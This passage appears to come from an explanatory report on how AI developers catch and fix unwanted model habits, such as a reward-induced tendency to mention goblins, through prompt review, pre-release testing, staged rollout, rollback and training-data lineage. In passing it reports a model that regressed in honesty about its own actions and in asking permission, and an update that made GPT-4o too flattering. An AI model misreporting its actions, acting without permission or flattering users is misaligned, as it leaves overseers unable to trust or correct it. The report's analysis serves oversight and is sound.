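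OpenAI has a partial answer to this criticism, because it added the instruction after tracing the goblins to the reward, and it also changed the training. Retraining GPT-5.5 from an earlier stage would have been a lot of work to remove a harmless metaphor, so a line in the prompt was a sensible stopgap until the next model. OpenAI also says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing model behaviour, which partly addresses the broader complaint, although it has not described them in detail.

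The objection is stronger against a ban that stays in place indefinitely. While the ban is in place, a drop in goblin mentions could mean that training has improved or only that the model follows the ban more reliably. Engineers can distinguish these by regularly running a sample of requests without the ban. Once the rate of mentions in that sample is acceptable, they can remove the ban. If the rate is rising, they have found a training problem that users can't yet see. OpenAI has not said whether it does this.

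If Codex answers written under the goblin ban become training examples, and the ban itself is left out, the next model may learn to avoid goblins without being told to. That would fix the problem rather than work around it, but the model would also learn any excess caution about animals in those answers.

### Controls before and after release

Reviewing prompt changes would catch some faults before they reach anyone. xAI promised such reviews after Grok's failure in May 2025, and the failure in July showed that they need to cover all the text the model receives. For agents like Codex, this includes skill files and project instructions, which people don't usually think of as system prompts. OpenAI "strongly" recommends that developers audit the ones their models can read, because GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to what they contain. The trouble with users' names suggests that old instructions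 also need another review whenever the model changes, even if nobody has edited them.

Testing can stop a bad model from being released. OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed in honesty about its own actions and in asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). Those faults are much more serious than an unprompted mention of goblins, so a topic intrusion would probably have to be frequent or offensive to stop a release.

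Staged release limits the damage from faults that testing misses. Suppose a bot answers a million requests a day, and a faulty new prompt makes it mention South Africa in 30% of its answers. If engineers take four hours to notice, the bot posts about 50,000 of these replies. If the new prompt is used for only 1% of requests at first, the bot posts about 500 in the same four hours.

Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic first is much less useful for catching rare habits. In the earlier calculation, detecting a rise like that of "goblin" after GPT-5.1 required about 95,000 responses from the new version, and 1% of this bot's traffic would take nearly ten days to produce that many. Companies are more likely to catch such habits by replaying old conversations before release, or by keeping the old version running for a small group of users long afterwards.

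OpenAI's August 2026 update is an example of staging by product. ChatGPT moved to new versions of GPT-5.6, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI labels the versions by month, so engineers can trace a change in behaviour to the right one. But the products receive different requests, so comparing them would be a poor test for unprompted mentions of goblins.

If a stage goes badly, the company needs a previous version to return to. OpenAI had one when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Returning to the previous version would have helped less with the goblins, because GPT-5.4 was already bringing them up unprompted before GPT-5.5 replaced it, and users would have lost the newer model's improvements.

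Training needs a different safeguard, a record of which rewards and datasets went into each model. Suppose that developers used reward R to train model A, put some of A's answers into dataset D, and then used D to train model B. If the record includes all three links, an engineer who finds a fault in R can see at once that B may have inherited it, even if nobody used R to train B directly. With such a record, OpenAI would have known on the day of the diagnosis which models and datasets to check. The record would not have revealed that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins, and GPT-5.5 would still have started training too soon. A company that needs to train a narrow style can also use persona-preserving regularization to keep that style from spreading to the default persona.

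The record should include the system prompt the model had when it wrote each answer. Developers could then keep that prompt attached when they reuse the answer, so that a joke written for the Nerdy personality does not become a training example for the default persona.
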